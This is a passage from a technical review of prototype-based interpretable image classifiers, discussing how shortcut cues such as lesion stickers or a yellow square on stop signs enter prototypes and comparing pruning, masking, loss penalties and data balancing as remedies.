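Proto-RSet guarantees that the new model fits the training data nearly as well as the old one. But in a dataset with a shortcut, a model can fit the training data well because it uses the shortcut.

In the example with two prototypes, suppose the first shows a yellow square on a stop sign and the second shows the lettering. Every stop sign in the training set has both, so the two prototypes respond together and the software allows the first to be removed. If the second responds only to the lettering, the repair has worked. But if it also responds to the square, as many of the stop-sign prototypes did, raising its weight from 2 to 4.7 restores the square's influence through a prototype whose picture shows lettering. The training data can give the same ellipsoid in both cases, so the calculation cannot distinguish them.

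A refusal is just as ambiguous. The software refuses to remove a prototype when the others can't make up for the lost information, which could mean that the prototype detects something essential or a very strong shortcut. Because training loss is a poorer guide when the data contain a confound, Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit on it in the user study from 10 to 20 per cent above the minimum. That makes more removals possible, but the loss is still calculated from the same photographs with squares.

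Donnelly and colleagues encountered this problem in their work on HAM10000, a set of 11,720 skin-lesion images in seven categories. Their ProtoPNet had 21 prototypes, and they judged that 10 of them either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine, and accuracy on the test images rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth, which seemed to be confounded. When they removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

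The paper presents the refusal as an advantage because it warned the user about a change that would have badly damaged the model. That warning is useful, but a fall of 12.5 points on images from the same collection is also what one would expect if the prototype had been detecting a strong shortcut. A doctor who rejected the prototype might still be right, and the model would then need better evidence than it can get by reweighting its existing prototypes.

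Donnelly and colleagues found a way to remove all 10 suspect prototypes. They first added 25 new prototypes, using randomly chosen patches from the training images. Nine of these were mostly background, so they removed those nine along with the 10 suspects. The remaining 27 prototypes gave the same test accuracy as the original model.

The new prototypes must have replaced whatever information the tenth had supplied. They may have used relevant features of the lesions, or they may have supplied the same irrelevant information in a less obvious form, since their vectors came from the same network and could reflect parts of the image outside the displayed patch. Finding out which would require a test on clean images or edited ones, and the study reports neither.

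One improvement would be to choose the weights using images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Nauta and colleagues note that retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on a small set of such images can work well, and they suggest trying this after disabling prototypes. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* develops a related idea for models that first recognise named concepts and then use them to predict a label. An expert removes the unwanted concepts, and the method uses that feedback to label individual training images so that retraining can counteract the bias. The same approach could suit prototype models if the network has learned features worth reweighting.

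### Why pruning worked on skin lesions and failed on stop signs

The skin-lesion and stop-sign studies used different models, images and tests, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. The backdoor experiment, in which a yellow square made the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs, is the closest match to the skin-lesion study. In both, the investigators added a cue to images of one class and checked whether the model's prediction changed to another class.

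| | Skin lesions | Square on every stop sign | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes removed | 43 | 2 of 10 for the class | 1 of 10 for the class |
| How the investigators chose them | Masks of the stickers | Heatmaps and trial removals | Heatmaps |
| Had the model learned valid cues? | Yes | Very few | Yes |
| Last layer refitted? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did pruning work before any refit? | Mostly | No | No |

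The amount of the cue that pruning removed probably matters most. Nauta and colleagues used the masks to find nearly all the sticker prototypes, whereas Gautam and colleagues removed only the prototypes whose heatmaps looked suspicious. Their more precise relevance maps later showed that almost all the speed-limit prototypes in the backdoor model responded to the square, including those that displayed ordinary speed-limit signs.

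PIP-Net's design may also have helped. It pushes each patch towards a single prototype, so fewer prototypes should respond to both a sticker and a lesion. ProtoPNet has no such constraint, so one prototype can combine a sign's lettering with the square below it. This explanation is an inference, because neither study trained both designs on the same marked images.

Refitting on marked data can undo a removal, but it can't be the original reason these repairs failed. The refit strengthened the square's influence again in the model trained with a square on every stop sign. However, that model was already failing on most bare signs before the refit, and the backdoor model was already failing on most marked ones. Nauta and colleagues didn't refit their model, so their repair wasn't tested this way. If they had refitted it on the original images, any prototypes that still responded weakly to stickers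 could have gained weight, because every original image with a sticker was benign.

A better explanation for the failure on bare stop signs is that the model had not learned valid cues. Every training sign had a square on it, so training did little to make the model learn anything else, and pruning can't create a feature that the network never learned. PIP-Net had learned other evidence for both classes and could use it to classify images once the sticker prototypes were gone.

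Such evidence can also be missing for only some images. For example, the repaired PIP-Net abstained on about half of the hip X-rays taken from the emergency-room view.

But the backdoor model still misread nearly all the marked stop signs after pruning, even before the refit, although it had valid cues left. The square's influence most likely survived in the other prototypes. Removing those too would have left the model with almost no evidence for speed limits. Once a cue is mixed into nearly every prototype of a class, the prototype vectors have to change, which requires retraining the network.

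## Preventing wrong prototypes during training

A model is hard to repair once a cue appears in most of a class's prototypes, as the yellow square did in the stop-sign models. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep the model from learning the cue. Some restrict where in an image a prototype may match, and others change the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

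### Marks from a radiologist

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) started with an ordinary ProtoPNet trained on mammograms. Its validation accuracy was high, but its predictions relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. More data might have helped, but they had only 1,136 images of breast masses, from 484 patients. Instead, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of 30 images, and they built a new model, IAIA-BL, whose training penalises prototypes for matching anywhere else.

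The marks trace the mass's margin (edge), a feature that helps radiologists judge whether the mass is cancer. IAIA-BL classifies margins as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (spiky). It then estimates the probability of malignancy from its scores for these three types alone.

For a marked image $x_i$, let $m_i$ be a mask that is 0 on the pixels the radiologist marked as relevant and 1 everywhere else. Let $S_{p,i}$ be the grid of similarities between prototype $p$ and the image, and $D'$ the set of marked images. The added loss is:

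$$\text{Fine annotation} = \sum_{i\in D'}\Big(\sum_{p\in P_{y_i}}\lVert m_i\odot \text{Up}(S_{p,i})\rVert_2+\sum_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert S_{p,i}\rVert_2\Big)$$

"Up" enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and ⊙ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. For prototypes of the image's own class, the mask erases every match inside the marks, so only matches outside them add to the loss. The loss penalizes prototypes of other classes for matching anywhere in the image.

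In an invented example with four grid positions, leaving out the enlargement, a prototype has a similarity of 3 to a text label, 1 to the margin and 0.5 to each of two patches of healthy tissue. The penalty is √(3² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 3.1. A prototype with a similarity of 3 to the margin and 0.5 to each of the other positions would have a penalty of about 0.9.

Thirty images with detailed marks can influence the whole model because the same network and prototypes process every image. The other images have rectangles drawn around the mass, and training penalises matches outside them, so the detailed marks matter most for irrelevant features inside the rectangle. If such a feature appeared in 5 per cent of images, there would be a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 contained it.

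The order of training provides another safeguard. The network and prototypes learn only from the margin labels, and a separate last step learns how margin types relate to malignancy. A scanner mark that predicts malignancy therefore helps the prototypes only if it also predicts the margin type. It often will, since spiculated masses are more likely to be malignant.

IAIA-BL scored an AUROC of 0.84 for malignancy, meaning the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. An ordinary VGG-16 network scored 0.87, and radiologists scored an estimated 0.91. With only 78 test images, the gap of 0.03 between the two networks could easily be due to chance. Barnett and colleagues found that IAIA-BL classified margin types no less accurately than the ordinary network, and report that the detailed marks improved both performance and explanations.

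Barnett and colleagues' comparison of IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet doesn't isolate the effect of the radiologist's marks, because IAIA-BL also changes the scoring. It averages the best 5 per cent of positions (nine out of 196) instead of taking the single best one, and they credit this change with a dramatic improvement. They also judge the explanations by activation precision, which is measured against the radiologist's marks. The loss acts on the same enlarged grid as this measure, so training can raise activation precision even if the model still uses the rest of the image.

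### Keeping prototypes on the object

A radiologist's time is expensive, so other designs use cheaper information about where the object is. ProtoMask, by Meinert and colleagues, uses a general-purpose segmentation model to divide a photograph into regions. It then cuts out a rectangle around each region, enlarges it and passes it through the network separately. Each cut-out produces one vector, and ProtoMask compares each prototype with all the vectors and keeps the best match. Nothing outside a cut-out can affect its vector, which removes much of the receptive-field problem.

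Two segmentation models, SAM2 and SLIT, were tested on the 200 bird species. "Background overlap" is the share of highlighted pixels that fall outside the bird.

| Model | Photographs | Accuracy | Background overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMask with SAM2 | Whole, then segmented | 73.0% | 29.6% |
| ProtoMask with SLIT | Whole, then segmented | 60.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtoPNet | Whole | 63.5% | 55.7% |
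| ProtoPNet | Cropped to the bird | 68.6% | 25.8% |
| PIP-Net | Whole | 71.8% | 77.2% |
| PIP-Net | Cropped to the bird | 74.4% | 62.2% |
| ProtoPool | Whole | 67.2% | 54.6% |
| ProtoPool | Cropped to the bird | 67.7% | 72.8% |

ProtoMask doesn't use the dataset's hand-drawn boxes, so the fairest comparison is with models trained on whole photographs. Compared with ProtoPNet, the SAM2 version nearly halves the background overlap and is 9.5 points more accurate. Cropping ProtoPNet's photographs to the bird reduces the overlap about as much, but the cropped model's overlap varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 14.7 points).

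The prototypes also became less specific. They often cover a large part of the bird, and they land on the same body part only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the cropped ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation models, which rarely pick out the same part in different photographs of a species. A user can be fairly confident that such a prototype represents a bird, but will struggle to tell which feature of the bird matters.

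ProtoMask allows background prototypes. A background object such as a branch can be its own region, with its own cut-out, and whether a prototype uses it depends on training. The cut-outs are rectangles, so they also include some of whatever surrounds a part.

*Diverse by Design* instead adds a penalty to a ProtoPNet-style model in which each of a species' ten prototypes receives its own version of the image's features. For each prototype and image, it calculates what fraction of the total similarity lies on the background:

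$$B = \frac{\text{sum of similarities on the background}}{\text{sum of all similarities}}$$

The penalty is the amount by which $B$ exceeds a threshold, averaged over prototypes and images. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a prototype with 60 per cent of its similarity on the background has a penalty of 0.3, and one with 25 per cent has none.

The penalty raised accuracy on the birds only from 81.6 to 81.7 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for ProtoPNet. The study's closest measure to background use is Coverage, which combines the share of prototypes that land on a bird part with the share of parts that have a prototype. Coverage was 0.443 for ProtoPNet, 0.589 for the new design without the penalty and 0.596 with it. In a separate series of runs, Coverage rose from 0.446 to 0.596 as the penalty grew stronger. But that series starts far below the 0.589 reported for the model with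 no penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty helped.

Coverage can also miss prototypes that use the background, because it counts a prototype as landing on a part if the highlighted region covers enough of that part, even if the region extends far beyond the bird.

The penalty has a similar loophole because it adds up similarities over the whole grid, while the model scores an image by the highest one. Suppose a 7 by 7 grid has 30 positions on the bird with a similarity of 1 each, 18 on the background with 0.2 each, and one on a background branch with 4.6. The background's share is 8.2 out of 38.2, or 21 per cent, so with a threshold of 0.3 the prototype goes unpenalised, even though its entire score of 4.6 comes from the branch.

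Lowering the threshold would catch this case, but thresholds below 0.1 reduce performance. The best accuracy, 82.0 per cent, came from allowing 20 to 25 per cent of the similarity to fall on the background. According to the paper, stricter limits may exclude useful features at the edge of the bird.

### Filtering patches before training

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts a gazelle's sex from automatic wildlife camera photographs. Males and females may appear in different places and seasons, so the surroundings can predict the sex. The model uses DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer that stays fixed throughout training, to turn each photograph into 196 patch vectors.

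A transformer of this kind also builds a summary of the whole image, and its attention weights show how much each patch contributes to it. The software keeps the 30 per cent of patches with the highest weights, on the assumption that these mostly show the animal. It groups their vectors into sets of 4 to 12 and chooses 96 sets as the starting prototypes. A prototype can therefore represent two separate horns. If one horn is hidden, its vectors can remain unmatched instead of being matched to a bush.

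The attention filter applies only when the software chooses the starting prototypes. Training then adjusts them using all 196 patches, including those that show habitat. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues acknowledge that habitat prototypes remain possible, and three of the prototypes they display did capture habitat, though these were the least influential of those displayed.

The test used 240 images from eight cameras that had supplied no training images, which makes it more demanding than a random split. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for males and females.

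| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 0.703 |
| PIP-Net with prototypes of several sizes | 0.754 |
| New model | 0.878 |
| New model without its habitat prototypes | 0.874 |
| Simple linear classifier on the same DINOv3 vectors | 0.891 |

Most of the improvement over PIP-Net probably comes from DINOv3, since a linear classifier with no prototypes did even better on the same vectors. None of these comparisons removes the attention filter, so they don't show how many habitat prototypes the filter prevented.

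Performance dropped only slightly when the habitat prototypes were removed, and Boneh Shitrit and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that the model relies on anatomy instead of shortcuts. In a vision transformer, every patch vector can draw on the whole image, so a prototype displayed on a gazelle's neck could still carry information about the vegetation around it. The drop also may not be real, because the paper lists the same F1 scores for each sex before and after the removal. The good results on new cameras are stronger evidence that the model uses anatomy, because shortcuts tied to one camera's location should fail there, although a habitat difference that holds across the whole region would still work.

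### What a mask lets through

All these methods assume that the legitimate evidence and the shortcut are in different places. The sticky note on a stop sign breaks this assumption because it is inside the sign's outline. An ordinary object mask would include the note, and ProtoMask might give it its own cut-out. A person drawing detailed marks could leave the note out, but only after recognising it as a problem.

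A cue that covers the whole image is even harder to exclude. Delzer and Bender use microscope images of breast cancer metastases in which one hospital's images look pink and another's purple. If cancer is more common in the purple images, even a perfect outline of the tumour will contain purple tissue, and a prototype can match the right cells because of their colour. Scanner noise on a mammogram causes the same problem. IAIA-BL's marks can keep a prototype on the margin of a mass, but they can't control which property of those pixels it responds to.

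Background outside the mask can also affect a vector through its receptive field. The losses in IAIA-BL and *Diverse by Design* don't restrict which pixels influence a match, so a match positioned on the object incurs little penalty even if it depends partly on the background. ProtoMask excludes everything outside the cut-out, but not the strip of background inside the rectangle.

### More plausible maps, similar behaviour

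A penalty that moves the heatmap onto the object may change which features the model uses, or it may change only the heatmap. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on ordinary image classifiers without prototypes. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained a network to identify the item. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item's class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training images. In the main test it matched 10 per cent of the time, which is chance with ten classes.

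They used the outline of the clothing in four ways during training:

- **Foreground only:** also train on copies with a plain background.
- **Object removed:** discourage confident answers when the item is covered up.
- **Penalty outside:** penalise a heatmap for highlighting anything off the item.
- **Matching:** reward a heatmap for resembling the item's outline.

The penalty outside the item is the most similar to IAIA-BL's loss. This penalty and the matching reward raised the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on the main test by at most 1.6 points. Training on foreground-only copies improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same test.

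They also tested each network on pictures that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Foreground-only training most reliably shifted the network towards the clothing, especially when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly predictive background. It helped less with the tint because a tinted shirt is still tinted after the background is removed.

One test combined all four methods against a corner square that matched the class 95 per cent of the time. Accuracy improved, and the heatmaps moved onto the clothing. But when Dembinsky and colleagues altered pixels in the order the heatmaps ranked them, the rankings predicted the network's behaviour less well than before. They interpret this to mean that training had shifted the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it had shifted what the network relied on.

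These results carry over only partly to prototype models. An ordinary network's heatmap is calculated separately from its answer, so training can change the heatmap without changing the answer much. In ProtoPNet, the similarity map is part of the calculation that produces the answer. If a penalty removes every strong match on a corner label, the prototype's score can no longer come from the label's own position, so the penalty should affect behaviour more directly. But the label can still influence the score through the vector at another position, and the map would then look correct even though the score depended partly on the label. The corner-square test would be easy to repeat on IAIA-BL or *Diverse by Design*, with the square pasted onto images of the wrong class.

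### Changing the training images

Changing the training data so that a cue no longer predicts the label avoids the receptive-field problem. Using the cue then doesn't help the network classify images, whether the cue is encoded in the feature vector for its own patch or in one for another part of the image.

The simplest change is to remove the images that contain the cue. In the skin-lesion data that Nauta and colleagues used, about half of the 16,998 benign training images had a sticker. Removing those would leave roughly 8,500 benign images and all 2,192 malignant ones. The model could no longer learn that stickers mean "benign", but it also wouldn't learn to ignore them. If the stickers came mainly from one clinic, removal would also discard most of that clinic's patients. Removal isn't an option when every image of a class has the cue, as with the stop signs.

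Balancing keeps the cue but makes it equally common in every class. If half of the malignant training images also had stickers, the share of training images with stickers would rise from about 44 to 50 per cent, but seeing a sticker would no longer change the odds of malignancy.

 

The original data contain no malignant images with stickers, so an experimenter would have to paste stickers into about 1,100 of them. The network might then learn to tell pasted stickers from real ones. Pasting some into benign images too would guard against that. Hoffmann and colleagues balanced a cue in this way by compressing a random half of their images, which worked even though the cue covered every pixel.

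Swapping backgrounds breaks the link between a species and its usual scenery. The experimenter cuts out each bird and pastes it onto backgrounds from photos of other species, so that water, for example, no longer goes with gulls. The foreground-only copies in Dembinsky and colleagues' study are the closest equivalent that has been tested, and they support the idea for backgrounds that can be separated from the object. Swapping can't remove a cue on the bird itself, and it discards any legitimate information about habitat.

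### What someone has to know in advance

The methods differ in how much they demand before training starts:

| Method | What someone must know or supply |
|---|---|
| Detailed marks (IAIA-BL) | Where the legitimate evidence is |
| Object masks or segments | Where the object is, and that the cue lies outside it |
| Removing images | What the cue is, and which images have it |
| Balancing | What the cue is, which images have it, and enough exceptions in each class |
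| Swapping backgrounds | That the background is the problem, and where the object is |
| Generated counterexamples | No named cue, but a reliable judge of altered images |

The last row refers to counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the methods that Delzer and Bender compared on ordinary networks. A generative model alters an image slightly until the classifier's prediction changes. A person then judges whether the altered image shows the newly predicted class. If it doesn't, the classifier has relied on something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if strengthening a watermark changes the prediction to "smiling", the altered image becomes a training example of an unsmiling face with a strong watermark.

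Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task difficult by giving most training sets 800 images, with only eight examples of each rare combination of class and cue. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged equally over all four combinations. Methods that needed cue labels received correct ones. In the first two rows, the cue matches the class in 98 per cent of images. In the third, the cue appears in half the images of one class and is rare in the other. The last row uses a natural link between an ovarian follicle's size and its stage of growth.

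| Cue | Uncorrected | Retrain last layer on a balanced subset | Give more weight to the worst group | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on faces | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Hospital colour, both classes | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Hospital colour, one class | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

In the first three rows, balancing by discarding images left only 32 of the 800 images, which explains much of the method's weak performance on the watermark. The follicle data had enough exceptions for a balanced set of 372 images, and there the method came within about a point of CFKD.

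CFKD had the best average accuracy in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tested, but it did not help with the hospital colour when only one class was affected. In place of a human expert, the judge was a network trained on unbiased data, which would not exist in practice. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

When nobody has labelled the cue, the other methods need a way to find it. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps, but they could report results with its labels for only five of the nine settings. Even in those five, people who already knew what the cue was had to do extensive tuning to find usable groups.

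Choosing between corrected models raises the same difficulty. Each validation set in the 800-image experiments had 200 images, with two for each rare combination, so a single image could change a combination's measured accuracy by 50 points. Ordinary validation accuracy did not help, because the uncorrected model in the second row scored 99 per cent on it.
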